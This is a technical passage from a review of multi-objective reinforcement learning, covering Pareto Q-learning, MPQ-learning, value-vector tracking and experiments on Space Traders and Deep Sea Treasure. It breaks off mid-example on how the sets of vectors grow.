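In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved that stationary policies produce a convex set of value vectors in discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, provided that the policies may be stochastic. Every point on the set's Pareto front is therefore optimal under some non-negative weighting. Researchers had long assumed that the set was irregularly shaped and that no weighting could reach some parts of the front. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that convexity also follows from older work on constrained decision processes.

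By the theorem, DI is no longer on the front once randomisation is allowed, and it is still not optimal for any k. Even then, a user cannot always select a particular point on the front by choosing weights. The 0.65/0.35 mixture is optimal only at k = 90, where it ties with TI, II and every other mixture of the two. An algorithm given k = 90 may return any of them, and at k = 90.001 it must return II.

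Lu and colleagues give this as one reason learning algorithms find so few of the available trade-offs. Almost every weighting leads to a corner, and someone looking for a point on a flat side does not know its exact weighting in advance. Their other reason is that most algorithms favour deterministic policies, which rules out nearly all of the front.

They add a bonus for entropy to every objective. Entropy measures the randomness of the agent's choices, and it is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus curves the flat sides, so that each weighting has a single best value vector and a small change in the weights moves that vector only slightly. Suppose the trader can choose only between the indirect route and the teleporter on the way out, always returns indirectly, and gets a bonus worth one time unit per unit of entropy.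 The best probability of taking the indirect route out is then 0.5 at k = 90 and 0.35 at k of about 85.9, so the user can get the mixture by adjusting k.

The drawback is that the agent solves a slightly different problem. In tests on four simulated robots, the algorithm had higher average returns under random weightings than earlier methods based on weighted sums, and its results varied less between training runs. But on one of the robots, a hopper, too large a bonus lowered final performance. Because the tests measured average returns, they are better evidence for more reliable training than for finer control by the user.

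Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, also object that weighted sums give the user poor control, and prefer to change the utility function. Their Tchebycheff method multiplies a policy's shortfall from the best achievable value on each objective by a weight, and minimises the largest result. It can select DI even among deterministic policies. If a unit of success counts for 150 units of time, DI's weighted shortfalls are 0.1 × 150 = 15 for success and 14.5 for time, so its score is 15. II scores 22, TI scores 22.5, and DT and TT score higher still.

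### When the average is not what matters

The argument for mixtures depends on mean returns, but no single mission has the mean return. Under DI, 90 per cent of missions succeed after 16 units of time, and the rest fail after 1 unit. Under the 0.65/0.35 mixture, 35 per cent succeed after 22 units, about 55 per cent succeed after 10, and nearly 10 per cent fail immediately.

Suppose a customer pays only if the trader is home within 16 units. DI meets this deadline 90 per cent of the time and the mixture about 55 per cent. No mixture of the nine policies does better than DI, because the other eight each meet the deadline at most 85 per cent of the time. This customer cares about the mean utility of returns (ESR), so DI is the best policy even though its mean return is worse.

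Medical treatment raises the same difficulty. Vamplew and colleagues describe a plan that trades the likelihood of a cure against the severity of side effects. Each patient is treated only once and so cares about that one outcome. A hospital might randomise between an aggressive plan and a mild one and get better averages on both counts than a moderate plan would give. Every patient would still receive one of the two extremes, and the better averages wouldn't help a patient who would have chosen the moderate plan.

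Grand-Clément adds that a randomised treatment policy may be hard to explain to the people who carry it out. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, object more broadly that methods based on expected returns ignore preferences about how outcomes are distributed. They give autonomous driving as an example and propose comparing whole distributions of returns instead.

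Sometimes the average is what matters, as when one company runs thousands of missions and pools the results. Randomising can also make a policy fairer. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) treats each objective as the interest of a different person and uses a utility function that puts the largest weight on whoever is worst off. In the earlier one-state example, repeating a single action achieves (30, 0), (0, 30) or (10, 10). With weights of 0.8 on the lower value and 0.2 on the higher, the first two score 6 and the third scores 10. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two actions gives an average of (15, 15), which scores 15.

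Siddique and colleagues state that, for utility functions like theirs, the convex coverage set always contains a best policy. The example shows that this holds only if random mixtures of the stored policies count as part of the set. The smallest convex coverage set here consists of (30, 0) and (0, 30), neither of which is as fair as the (10, 10) it leaves out.

### Which set to compute

For users who care about the utility of the mean return (SER), Roijers and colleagues base the choice on whether the utility function is a weighted sum and whether the agent may randomise. If either is true, a convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies is enough. A user with a weighted sum picks a policy from the set, and a user with any other utility function can randomise among its policies.

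The full Pareto front is needed only if policies must be deterministic and nothing is known about the utility function except that more of an objective is never worse. In Space Traders, that means storing five vectors instead of three.

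## Pareto Q-learning: learning the sets from experience

White's recursion needs the transition probabilities and mean rewards in advance. A trader who doesn't know how often pirates strike can only fly the routes and record what happens. Van Moffaert and Nowé designed Pareto Q-learning to learn White's sets of vectors from such records, much as Q-learning learns single values. As far as they knew, it was the first algorithm of its kind that did not depend on weighted sums, so it could also find vectors like DI and DT, which are not the best under any weighting.

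### Matching vectors between two changing sets

Q-learning corrects a table entry by moving it part of the way toward a new estimate. When both the entry and the next state have sets of vectors, the algorithm must decide which vector in the next state's set to use to update each vector in the entry. Suppose the trader has good estimates and flies the indirect route from A to B again. The set for this route contains (1, −22), (0.9, −19.9) and (0.85, −12), and the set at B contains (1, −10), (0.9, −7.9) and (0.85, 0). The vector (1, −22) belongs with (1, −10), because both are values of going home by the indirect route. If the algorithm pairs it with the teleporter's (0.85, 0) instead, the target is (0, −12) + (0.85, 0) = (0.85, −12). With a learning rate of 0.5, the vector moves to (0.925, −17), which is the value of neither policy.

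Moving every vector toward every target avoids the choice, but three vectors then become nine after one update and 27 after the next.

Van Moffaert and Nowé considered using labels to match the vectors but rejected the scheme. The first time the trader flies from A to B, the algorithm would label each vector in B's set and copy the label to the matching vector at A. On later flights, it would update vectors that have the same label. They rejected this because B's set keeps changing while the agent learns.

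For example, there is a 52 per cent chance that the trader's first four teleports home all succeed. If they do, the average for the teleporter is (1, 0), which dominates the other two routes, so their vectors drop out of B's set and the matching vectors at A stop being updated. If the fifth attempt fails, the average falls to (0.8, 0) and both vectors return to B's set, but the algorithm has to learn the matching vectors at A from scratch. It also has to start from scratch when the trader tries a route home for the first time and a new vector appears. With a learning rate of 0.1, a vector that starts at zero needs 44 updates to come within 1 per cent of a fixed target. Early in training, a vector can switch between dominated and undominated many times, and each switch wastes the samples already used to learn it.

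### Storing the reward apart from the future

Van Moffaert and Nowé's solution is to average only the immediate reward. For each state and action, the algorithm stores R(s, a), the average reward vector so far, and ND(s, a), a copy of the next state's undominated set as it stood at the last visit. It adds the two only when it needs the value of the action:

Q(s, a) = { R(s, a) + γ v : v ∈ ND(s, a) }

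For the indirect route out of A, R is (0, −12) and the copy contains B's three vectors. When B's set changes, the next flight to B replaces the whole copy. If a vector disappears from B's set and later returns, one more flight restores it at A with its full value, because R has stayed at (0, −12). The algorithm does not have to match individual vectors, since the same R applies to all of them.

If each action always leads to the same next state, the whole algorithm is short:

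```
start with every set empty
for each episode:
    s ← the start state
    repeat until the episode ends:
        choose an action a by comparing the sets Q(s, ·)
        take a; observe the reward vector r and the next state s′
        ND(s, a) ← ND( union of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′ )
        n(s, a)  ← n(s, a) + 1
        R(s, a)  ← R(s, a) + ( r − R(s, a) ) / n(s, a)
        s ← s′
```

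A terminal state's only value is the zero vector, so the last action of an episode is worth R alone. As in ordinary Q-learning, information moves back one step per visit. If an agent keeps repeating a 19-step path, the final reward reaches the start state's set only on the 19th trip.

### Random transitions

If an action can lead to several states, a single copy is not enough, so the algorithm keeps a separate average reward R(s, a, s′) and set ND(s, a, s′) for each next state it has encountered. It also counts how often each next state has followed the action. It computes the action's value by combining one vector from each next state, as White's recursion does, weighted by the observed frequencies.

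Suppose the trader has taken the direct route out of A 20 times, reached B 18 times and met pirates twice. With the indirect route home, the estimate is

0.9 × [(0, −6) + (1, −10)] + 0.1 × (0, −1) = (0.9, −14.5)

This is the correct value of DI, but small samples can be misleading. If pirates had stopped two of the first ten flights, the estimate would have been (0.8, −13), and the true value of TI, (0.85, −8.5), dominates that. Two or more attacks in ten flights happen about 26 per cent of the time. The agent would then leave DI off its list for a while, but it would keep the counts and average rewards from which it recomputes the set.

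Van Moffaert and Nowé acknowledge that the counts amount to a small model of the environment and compare this to Dyna-Q, a version of Q-learning that also learns a model. In effect, the agent runs White's recursion on estimated rewards and probabilities, updating one state-action pair at a time.

### An argument for convergence, but no proof

Watkins and Dayan proved that ordinary Q-learning converges. Van Moffaert and Nowé don't prove this for Pareto Q-learning, but argue that it converges because the average rewards approach their true means and White's recursion converges when the rewards are known. Their argument leaves open whether the recursion still converges when its inputs keep changing and the agent's own choices determine which sets it updates.

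When two policies tie on one objective, the estimated values can all converge while the list of undominated vectors keeps changing. In Space Traders, IT and TI both succeed 85 per cent of the time, and TI dominates IT only because it is faster. But the agent estimates the teleporter's reliability separately at each planet. Whenever its estimate for B is slightly higher than its estimate for A, IT appears slightly safer than TI and stays in the set. More training shrinks the difference without removing it, so the agent still lists IT about half the time. ID has the same tie with DI, and TD with DT. This matters little to a user who treats tiny differences as noise, but it makes the list longer than the true front.

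The theory of the underlying equation is also recent. In *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026) prove a set-valued version of the Bellman equation for policies that may randomise. With one reward and discounting, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, but they show that the set-valued version has several. The largest is the set of achievable value functions and the smallest is the empty set, so a collection of sets can satisfy the equation and still leave out achievable policies. Their results assume known probabilities rather than learning from samples, so they do not supply the missing proof.

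### How the agent explores

An ordinary Q-learner often explores with an ε-greedy rule, taking a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. Sets of value vectors have no highest value, so Van Moffaert and Nowé tried three ways of comparing them.

The hypervolume rule picks the action whose set has the largest hypervolume. The counting rule pools the sets of all the actions, deletes the dominated vectors and picks the action with the most vectors left. The membership rule picks at random among the actions with at least one vector left.

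The rules behave differently in Space Traders. The table shows the three routes out of A once the agent has learned the correct sets. Hypervolume is measured from a success chance of 0 and a time of −25.

| Route out of A | Undominated vectors | Hypervolume | Chosen by hypervolume | Chosen by count | Chosen by membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 1 (II) | 11.6 | never | never | 1/3 of the time |
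| Direct | 2 (DI, DT) | 16.4 | never | tied | 1/3 of the time |
| Teleport | 2 (TI, TT) | 20.2 | always | tied | 1/3 of the time |

Under the first two rules, the agent takes the indirect route only when it moves at random, although that is the only route that guarantees success. Random moves become rarer during training. In one experiment, Van Moffaert and Nowé set ε, the probability of a random move, to 0.997 raised to the number of the episode, which gives about 22 per cent at episode 500 and 5 per cent at episode 1,000. The hypervolume rule also depends on the reference point, which they advise setting at the worst possible value of each objective.

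### The Pyramid and the pressurised sea

Van Moffaert and Nowé averaged each of their results over 50 runs. In their first test problem, the Pyramid, the agent starts in a corner of a grid and moves in one of four directions, but 5 per cent of the time a random move replaces the one it chose. Each step gives a reward of about −1 on both objectives, with a little noise. The episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, whose horizontal and vertical positions are the two final rewards. The Pareto front is a straight line.

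All three rules brought the agent close to the hypervolume of the full front, and the membership rule did slightly better than the other two after about 100 iterations. Van Moffaert and Nowé found that the other two rules kept ranking incomparable vectors, so the agent favoured some parts of the grid and stopped updating its estimates for others. They also ran the policies corresponding to the learned vectors, using a retrieval method described in the next section, and the average returns approached the estimates.

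In the second problem, the Pressurized Bountiful Sea Treasure, a submarine looks for treasure on a grid of 10 by 11 squares. The three objectives are a valuable treasure, a short trip and low water pressure. Pressure rises with depth, so the best way to reach any treasure is to stay at the surface as long as possible and then dive. There are ten treasures and ten undominated policies. Nothing in this problem is random, and the three rules performed almost identically. In such a problem, a single visit is enough to measure a reward exactly, so neglecting an estimate does not make it less accurate.

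### Deep Sea Treasure

The third problem, Deep Sea Treasure, is the most widely used of the three. It has the same kind of grid but only two objectives, time and treasure. The submarine starts at the top left, and each move costs one unit of time. The treasures are worth 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124, and the shortest paths to them take 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 13, 14, 17 and 19 steps, respectively. All ten pairs of treasure and time are on the Pareto front.

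Maximizing a weighted sum can select only the nearest or the farthest treasure. The two tie when the user would give up 123/18, or about 6.8, units of treasure to save a step, and every other treasure then scores at least 12 units less. The nearest treasure is best if the user would give up more than that per step, and the farthest is best if the user would give up less.

Van Moffaert and Nowé compared Pareto Q-learning with three methods that learn one policy per run, and gave each of them ten runs:

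- **Weighted sums.** Ten evenly spaced weightings found only the end points, (−1, 1) and (−19, 124). The reported hypervolume was 768, measured from (−25, 0), although the two end points alone give 762.
- **Chebyshev scalarisation.** This is the Tchebycheff method of the previous section applied to Q-values. It reached 957, even though it has no guarantee of finding a best policy, because its scores do not add up over time.
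- **A hypervolume-based learner.** It keeps an archive of vectors and takes the action that would add the most hypervolume to it. It ended slightly below the weighted sums, since nothing steers its ten runs toward different parts of the front.

Pareto Q-learning was slower at first, because weights direct each run toward a particular kind of policy, while its exploration rules give less guidance. It later overtook all three methods with every exploration rule. The membership rule gave the best final result despite the worst start, finding all ten policies on the full front, which has a hypervolume of 1,155.

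The experiment shows that the shape of the front does not limit the algorithm, but the problem is very small. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, count 60 squares that the submarine can reach. With four moves from each, a table needs only about 240 entries. They also prove that any policy that bumps into a wall is dominated, which removes many candidates. Their harder version adds fuel as a third objective and lets the submarine accelerate, which expands the table to as many as 355,740 entries.

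### The discount factor changes the front

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) repeated the Deep Sea Treasure comparison with public code and ten runs per method. Pareto Q-learning found nine of the ten policies they expected, Chebyshev scalarisation found three, and weighted sums found two. Pareto Q-learning settled after about 60,000 steps. The other methods took about 150,000 and had to be trained separately for each of eleven weightings.

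Pareto Q-learning found all nine vectors on the discounted front. The tenth policy, which Shah and Jeewa list as undiscovered, reaches a treasure worth 24 after 13 steps. With their discount factor of 0.9, it has a discounted value of 6.78 and a discounted time cost of 7.46. It is not on the discounted front because the treasure worth 16 after nine steps is better on both objectives, with a value of 6.89 and a cost of 6.13.

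This matters for anyone who hopes to choose preferences after training, because the discount factor must be set before training. MORL-Baselines' *Pareto Q-Learning*, the guide to the implementation that Shah and Jeewa used, gives 0.8 as the default. At that setting, even the largest treasure is no longer on the Pareto front, because its discounted value is 2.23, while the treasure of 50 is worth 2.75 and takes five fewer steps. A user who later asks for the largest treasure will not find it in the start state's undominated set. The guide also lists functions for the hypervolume and counting rules, with hypervolume as the default, but none for the membership rule that did best in the original experiments.

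Shah and Jeewa's scores also show how hypervolume can mislead. The two end points found by weighted sums had a hypervolume of 777.7, against 801.8 for the full front of nine policies. Judged by hypervolume alone, the two policies would seem 97 per cent as good as all nine.

They could not run Pareto Q-learning on their other problem, Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of objects, because the table would have needed entries for too many states and actions.

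### MPQ-learning: making labels work

Ruiz-Montiel, Mandow and Pérez-de-la-Cruz (2017) returned to labels in *A Temporal Difference Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, MPQ-learning, stores with each vector a list of the vectors it depends on, one for each next state. In Space Traders, the vector for DI would have a label pointing to the indirect route's vector at B and, once the trader had met pirates, a second label for the failure state.

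The first time the agent makes a transition, it copies each existing vector once for every vector in the next state's set, and labels each copy with the vector it corresponds to. If it has made the transition before, it moves each vector toward the one its label points to, using an ordinary learning rate. When the next state's set gains a vector, the agent adds a corresponding vector that starts from zero, and when a vector in that set becomes dominated, the agent deletes the corresponding one. To explore, it picks a random action 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the undominated vectors. At planet A, the shares would be 1/5 for the indirect route and 2/5 for each of the others.

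Ruiz-Montiel and colleagues compared MPQ-learning with repeated Q-learning under weighted sums. They chose the weights adaptively instead of using a fixed sweep. Their procedure takes two known policies, finds the weighting at which they tie, and trains again with it to look for a better policy between them. If weighted sums can reach n policies, with n at least 2, this finds them all in 2n − 1 runs. The test problems were Deep Sea Treasure and three versions with altered treasure values. The table gives the average number of training steps over 100 runs.

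| Version | Policies on the front | Reachable by weighted sums | Steps, weighted sums | Steps, MPQ-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 2 | 1.07 million | 1.26 million |
| DST-2 | 8 | 3 | 14.8 million | 23.9 million |
| DST-3 | 10 | 5 | 5.9 million | 4.6 million |
| DST-4 | 10 | 10 | 15.6 million | 6.3 million |

On the original problem, MPQ-learning found five times as many policies as the weighted-sum method and took 17 per cent more steps. On DST-4 both methods found all ten policies, and MPQ-learning needed less than half as many steps, so learning the whole set at once can be faster even for a user who only wants weighted sums. Ruiz-Montiel and colleagues speculate that the advantage grows with the share of the front that weighted sums can reach. DST-2 does not fit this pattern, because weighted sums can reach a larger share of its front than in the original problem, yet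 MPQ-learning did worse relative to weighted sums than it did on the original.

They did not run Pareto Q-learning on these problems, and they left random transitions to future work. Such transitions would be a hard test because, with the fixed learning rate of 0.1 that they used, the estimated success chance of DI would keep fluctuating around 0.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. That is more than the 0.05 difference between DI and TI, so vectors would keep entering and leaving the set.

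### Why labelled vectors keep coming back

Mandow and Pérez-de-la-Cruz, in *Pruning Dominated Policies in Multiobjective Pareto Q-learning*, later explained one reason MPQ-learning is slow. Suppose an agent can leave a room, which takes two steps and earns a reward of 1, or waste a step by walking in a circle first. With values written as (−steps, reward), the correct values are (−2, 1) for leaving at once and (−3, 1) for circling once first. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first estimate for leaving is (−0.2, 0.1). The first estimate for circling is a tenth of (−1, 0) + (−0.2, 0.1), or (−0.12, 0.01). Circling appears to take less time, so its vector is undominated. The agent then adds a vector for circling twice, which starts even closer to zero, and so on. Eventually it learns that circling is dominated and deletes the vector, but nothing prevents the vector from reappearing later with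 another optimistic estimate.

Pareto Q-learning avoids this problem when nothing is random. Its estimate of the average reward is exact after one visit, so if the agent already knows the value of leaving, the value of circling is immediately computed as (−1, 0) + (−2, 1) = (−3, 1) and never enters the undominated set.

Mandow and Pérez-de-la-Cruz's remedy is to keep dominated vectors but suspend them, along with every vector that depends on them. The agent continues to update a suspended vector but does not build new ones from it. If the vector later turns out to be undominated, its estimate is ready for use. On the first six columns of a Deep Sea Treasure grid, suspension cut the average training time by about two thirds, from 50,015 steps to 18,392. It also used about four times the memory, as the average peak number of stored vectors rose from 7,767 to 30,683.

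### Extensions and current use

*A Novel Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Pursuit-Evasion Game* (Hu, Zhao and Pan, 2025) adapts parts of Pareto Q-learning to a vehicle that must escape a pursuer, reach a target and avoid obstacles. The vehicle's position is continuous, so a table with one row per state would not work. Hu and colleagues use fuzzy rules instead. Each rule covers a range of situations, and the vehicle blends the actions that the relevant rules recommend. Every rule and action has a set of vectors, and the algorithm uses an evenly spaced sample of the front to limit computation. At least in their worked example, Hu and colleagues discard more vectors than Pareto dominance would. They give priority to the first objective and keep (4, 2, 1) but discard (3, 1, 2), which is better on the third. A user who cared most about avoiding obstacles might want the discarded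 vector.

*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) extends the algorithm to store whole distributions of returns instead of mean vectors. The membership rule can also be used in problems with a single reward. In *Scalability and Performance Trade-offs Between Q-Learning and Parallel Intensified Simulated Annealing* (2026), a Q-learner that schedules jobs on machines compares actions by their estimated value and by how rarely it has tried them. It then picks at random among those that no other action beats on both counts.

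Most of these methods still store a set for every state or rule. Van Moffaert and Nowé designed theirs for tasks that end and have a finite number of undominated policies, and they saw the table of sets as its main practical obstacle. They suggested fitting a curve to each set when there are two objectives, or a surface when there are three, so that the agent would learn the shape of the front instead of a list of points. Later research mostly took a different approach, and *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) describes work that built on Pareto Q-learning by training preference-conditioned policies.

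## Carrying out a chosen trade-off

After training, a user can look at the five vectors at planet A and pick DI, worth (0.9, −14.5). That vector is an average return over many missions, and the agent still has to find the actions that achieve it. The set of vectors at planet B doesn't show which route home corresponds to the vector the user chose at A.

### Tracking a vector

Van Moffaert and Nowé recover the actions one step at a time. The agent carries a target, which starts as the chosen vector. If nothing is random, it looks in each state for an action a and a stored vector v that satisfy

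R(s, a) + γ v = target

The agent subtracts an action's average immediate reward from the target vector, divides by γ, and looks for the result in the next state's set. If it finds a matching vector v, it takes that action, and v becomes the target in the next state. This works because Pareto Q-learning stores the average immediate reward separately from the vectors for future rewards.

Their example has two decisions and no discounting. The first state has only one action, a, with a reward of (0.2, 0). In the second state, actions b, c and d end the episode with rewards of (0.9, 0.5), (2.0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6). The start state therefore offers (1.1, 0.5), (2.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6). Suppose the user picks (2.2, 0.4). After action a, the agent computes

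(2.2, 0.4) − (0.2, 0) = (2.0, 0.4)

This is the vector for c, so the agent takes c. With γ = 0.9, the same path would be worth (2.0, 0.36) at the start. Subtracting (0.2, 0) leaves (1.8, 0.36), and dividing by 0.9 gives (2.0, 0.4) again.

The target also serves as the agent's memory, so two episodes can pass through the same state with different targets and continue differently. No stationary policy allows this. Feinstein and colleagues show that memory can also be needed when a user picks an achievable vector separately for each possible starting state. There may be no single policy, based only on the current state and the time, that achieves all of these vectors, but an agent that remembers its target can still achieve each one.

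### Why any undominated action will not do

A simpler agent might take any action that has an undominated vector in the current state, but this doesn't guarantee an undominated route. Van Moffaert and Nowé show this on an 8 × 8 grid with three Pareto-optimal paths. If the agent follows one path and switches to another where they meet, the whole route can be dominated even though every step lies on some optimal path.

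In Space Traders, all three routes have an undominated vector at both planets. A trader who picks a route at random at each planet follows each of the nine policies with probability 1/9, and four of them are dominated. The trader's average return is about (0.84, −11.3), which is worse on both objectives than the (0.85, −8.5) of policy TI.

### One target for each possible next state

With random transitions, the value of an action is an average over the states it can lead to:

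target = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The agent now needs a vector v(s′) for every possible next state. Suppose it follows DI and has taken the direct route out of A. Subtracting the mean reward of (0, −5.5) from (0.9, −14.5) leaves (0.9, −9). Nine missions in ten reach B, and the rest end with no further reward. The target at B is therefore (0.9, −9) / 0.9 = (1, −10), which is the value of the indirect route.

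Small mistakes in this calculation can change which route the agent takes. Suppose the agent did not divide by 0.9 and looked for the vector at B nearest to (0.9, −9), measuring distance as the sum of the absolute differences. The indirect and direct routes would tie, at a distance of 1.1 each. If it also subtracted the 6 units of time the flight actually took, instead of the mean of 5.5, the direct route would be nearer and the agent would follow DD, which is dominated. Roijers and colleagues, who studied this problem in 2021, also subtract the expected reward, because the promise concerns the mean return.

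The division gives a single answer here only because there is nothing left to decide after a failed mission. In the earlier example, an action leads with equal probability to a state with the set {(10, 0), (4, 4)} or to one with the set {(0, 10), (4, 4)}, and the user has chosen (5, 5). An agent that always picked the vector nearest to (5, 5) would pick (4, 4) in both states and deliver a dominated result. To deliver (5, 5) on average, it must aim for (10, 0) in the first state and (0, 10) in the second. Each target is right only because the agent would have aimed for the other one in the other state.

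### Matching noisy estimates

Learned values rarely match a target exactly, so Van Moffaert and Nowé let the agent take the action whose estimated value is nearest to the target, measured by the same sum of absolute differences (the Manhattan distance). On the Pyramid, they tracked one chosen vector up to 100 times, and the average return moved steadily closer to the estimate.

Nearest matching can fail when the estimates are poor. Suppose bad luck early in training makes both the direct route and the teleporter look less safe than they are, and a user picks DI when its estimated value is (0.8, −13). The estimates later become accurate, but the agent keeps the old target. DI's true value is now 1.6 away from that target, while DD, worth (0.81, −12.61), is only 0.4 away, so the agent follows DD. Another action's vector dominates DD, but the tracking procedure still includes DD in its search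 because it searches each action's own set. Matching only against the five undominated vectors at A would prevent this particular error.

Which vector is nearest also depends on how the objectives are scaled. In the Manhattan distance, a tenth of a unit of time counts as much as ten percentage points of success, so in Space Traders the distance depends mostly on time.

### Searching for the right combination

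When an action can lead to several next states, the agent has to find, at every step, the combination of vectors whose average best fits the target. If an action can lead to X states, and each state has A actions with up to P vectors each, there are up to (AP)^X combinations.

Roijers and colleagues tested ways to do this on two randomly generated problems with two objectives. They assumed the transition probabilities were known and computed the sets with White's method. The smaller problem has 10 states, two actions and four possible next states for each action. Its sets hold 19,208 vectors, about 1,900 per state, which gives roughly 10¹³ combinations at each step. The larger problem has 20 states, three actions and seven possible next states for each action. Its sets hold only 7,971 vectors, but the extra next states raise the number of combinations to about 10¹⁸.

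One method, local search, starts from a random combination, changes one vector at a time, and keeps any change that improves the fit. It can stop at a combination that no single change improves, even though a better one exists, so the researchers also tried restarting it from several random combinations.

The other method uses information that planning already produces. Roijers and colleagues recorded which combination of next-state vectors White's recursion used to build each vector, and trained a small neural network on these records. The network takes the state, the action, the remaining target and the next state the agent reached, and predicts which vector to follow from there.

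They chose one undominated vector at random in each problem and followed it for 200 runs. The shortfall in the table is the largest amount by which the average return fell below the chosen vector on either objective.

| Method | Shortfall, smaller problem | Seconds per run | Shortfall, larger problem | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One local search | 0.231 | 5.7 | 0.404 | 4.2 |
| Ten random restarts | 0 | 15.2 | 0.317 | 7.1 |
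| Neural network | 0.052 | 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.1 |

Restarts achieved the chosen value vector on the smaller problem, but on the larger one even 25 of them fell far short of the network's result. Roijers and colleagues recommend the network because it is both fast and accurate, although the running times exclude its training time. They tested only one vector per problem, so the experiment gives little evidence about how often the network would miss a chosen vector by a wide margin.

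An agent could also keep the recorded combinations and look them up, as the labels in MPQ-learning would allow. This is straightforward in a task with a fixed end, such as Space Traders, where the record for DI is "indirect at B". In a process with no fixed end, White's method builds each round's vectors from the previous round's, so an exact lookup would need the sets from every round.

### When the right choice depends on other branches

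In the demonstration by Vamplew and colleagues, the user wants the fastest policy with a chance of success above 0.88. Applying this rule to the set at A gives DI, but applying it separately at each planet gives ID.

The mistake is using 0.88 as the threshold at B. The user cares about the success rate across all missions, including those that never reach B, so the chance of success needed at B depends on the route taken to get there.

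| Route out of A | Chance of reaching B | Chance needed at B | Fastest route home that meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 1.0 | 0.88 | Direct |
| Direct | 0.9 | 0.978 | Indirect |
| Teleport | 0.85 | 1.035 | None |

A trader who reaches B by the direct route has escaped the pirates, but should still take the indirect route home, because one mission in ten was lost on the way to B and the rest have to make up for it. The trader can't learn this from anything that happens after reaching B. A weighted sum avoids this problem because lost missions lower the total by the same amount whatever the trader does at B.

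Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati identified this difficulty in 2007, in planning with known probabilities.

### Tests of possible remedies

*Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (Ding, 2022) tested several remedies on Space Traders, and Ding and colleagues extended the work in 2024. All the methods learn a single policy for a threshold the user sets before training. Each test consisted of 20 training runs of 20,000 episodes, and the score was the number of runs that ended with the best policy.

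The baseline is a Q-learner that stores one vector per action and tracks the total expected reward so far. That total doesn't help at B because the reward for success arrives only at the end, so the success part of the total is zero whichever route the trader took. The baseline ended with DI in one run, ID in 13, II in four and IT in two.

Those scattered results have a separate cause: the learning rate stays at 0.01, so each success or failure keeps moving the estimates. DI's estimated chance of success fluctuates around 0.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, which is as large as its margin over the threshold. An unlucky streak can therefore disqualify DI, and a lucky one can qualify a policy that is too risky. Ding and colleagues removed this noise by gradually reducing the learning rate to zero. With these more accurate estimates, the baseline chose ID, the wrong policy, in all 20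 runs.

The first remedy penalizes failure by changing the reward for success to −1 whenever a mission fails, and lowers the threshold from 0.88 to 0.76 to match. A trader who took the direct route now arrives at B with an expected total of −0.1 for success. Adding the values of the three routes home gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, so only the indirect route meets the threshold. With this change, the agent found DI in 10 runs, and in all 20 with a decaying learning rate. But the remedy works only if the penalty immediately follows the risky action. When Ding and colleagues added a state that delayed the penalty by a step, the total at B went back to zero and none of the 20 runs found DI.

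**Statistics about other missions.** MOSS estimates how often the agent reaches each state and what it earns in missions that miss that state. It scores an action by its effect on the average over all missions. MOSS found DI in 15 of 20 runs, and in all 20 with a decaying learning rate. Ding and colleagues then changed the travel times so that ID, now worth (0.9, −15.5), was better than DI, worth (0.9, −18.7). MOSS never found ID, and with a decaying rate it chose DI every time. Its statistics include missions in which the agent was exploring, so the agent appears to miss B fairly often even if its chosen policy always gets there. This makes the direct route home seem too risky.

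Ding tried to fix this by gathering the statistics in separate phases without exploration. That version found DI in 13 runs of the original problem and ID in six runs of the changed one. A decaying learning rate did not improve the original result. Ding's explanation is that the statistics describe whatever policy the agent currently prefers, so an agent with the wrong policy collects evidence for keeping it. The lengths of the two phases must also be set by trial and error.

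The last remedy is to list all nine policies in advance and have the agent commit to one before each mission. The agent learns only the value of each complete policy, so it makes no separate choice at B.

| Method | Correct runs, constant learning rate | Correct runs, decaying learning rate | Correct runs, changed problem, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0 | – |
| Penalty for failure | 10 | 20 | 0 (delayed penalty) |
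| MOSS | 15 | 20 | 0 (changed times) |
| MOSS with separate phases | 13 | 13 | 6 (changed times) |
| Whole policies | 14 | 20 | 13 (changed times) |

Committing to a whole policy is the only remedy in the table that removes the cause, and its remaining errors come from noise. But the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Space Traders, with three actions and two states, has 3² = 9 policies. Deep Sea Treasure, with four moves from each of about 50 open-water squares, would have more than 10³⁰.

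Ding and colleagues suggest methods that adjust a whole policy directly instead of learning values for separate actions. However, most of these methods produce policies that choose actions partly at random, which some users cannot accept.

An agent that learns sets of vectors can also choose among complete policies at the start without listing them all, because it discards dominated vectors as it learns. Ding and colleagues did not test Pareto Q-learning, which uses running averages whose noise shrinks with experience, much as it does under a decaying learning rate. In Space Traders, a Pareto Q-learning agent would avoid the baseline's mistake at B if its estimates were accurate enough to separate 0.9 from 0.88 and it kept track of the vector it was following. In larger problems with random transitions, that tracking requires the search or the trained network that Roijers and colleagues studied.

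## How large the sets grow, and what is given up to shrink them

Space Traders needs only five vectors at planet A because the trader makes two decisions. With more decisions, the sets can grow very quickly, even in a problem with a single state.

### A million vectors from one state

In an example from Mandow and colleagues, an agent always stays in the same state and chooses between two actions, one worth (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). The discount factor is 0.5, so the first choice counts for 1, the second for 0.5, the third for 0.25 and so on. Each choice adds its amount to one objective or the other. Three choices can produce eight vectors:

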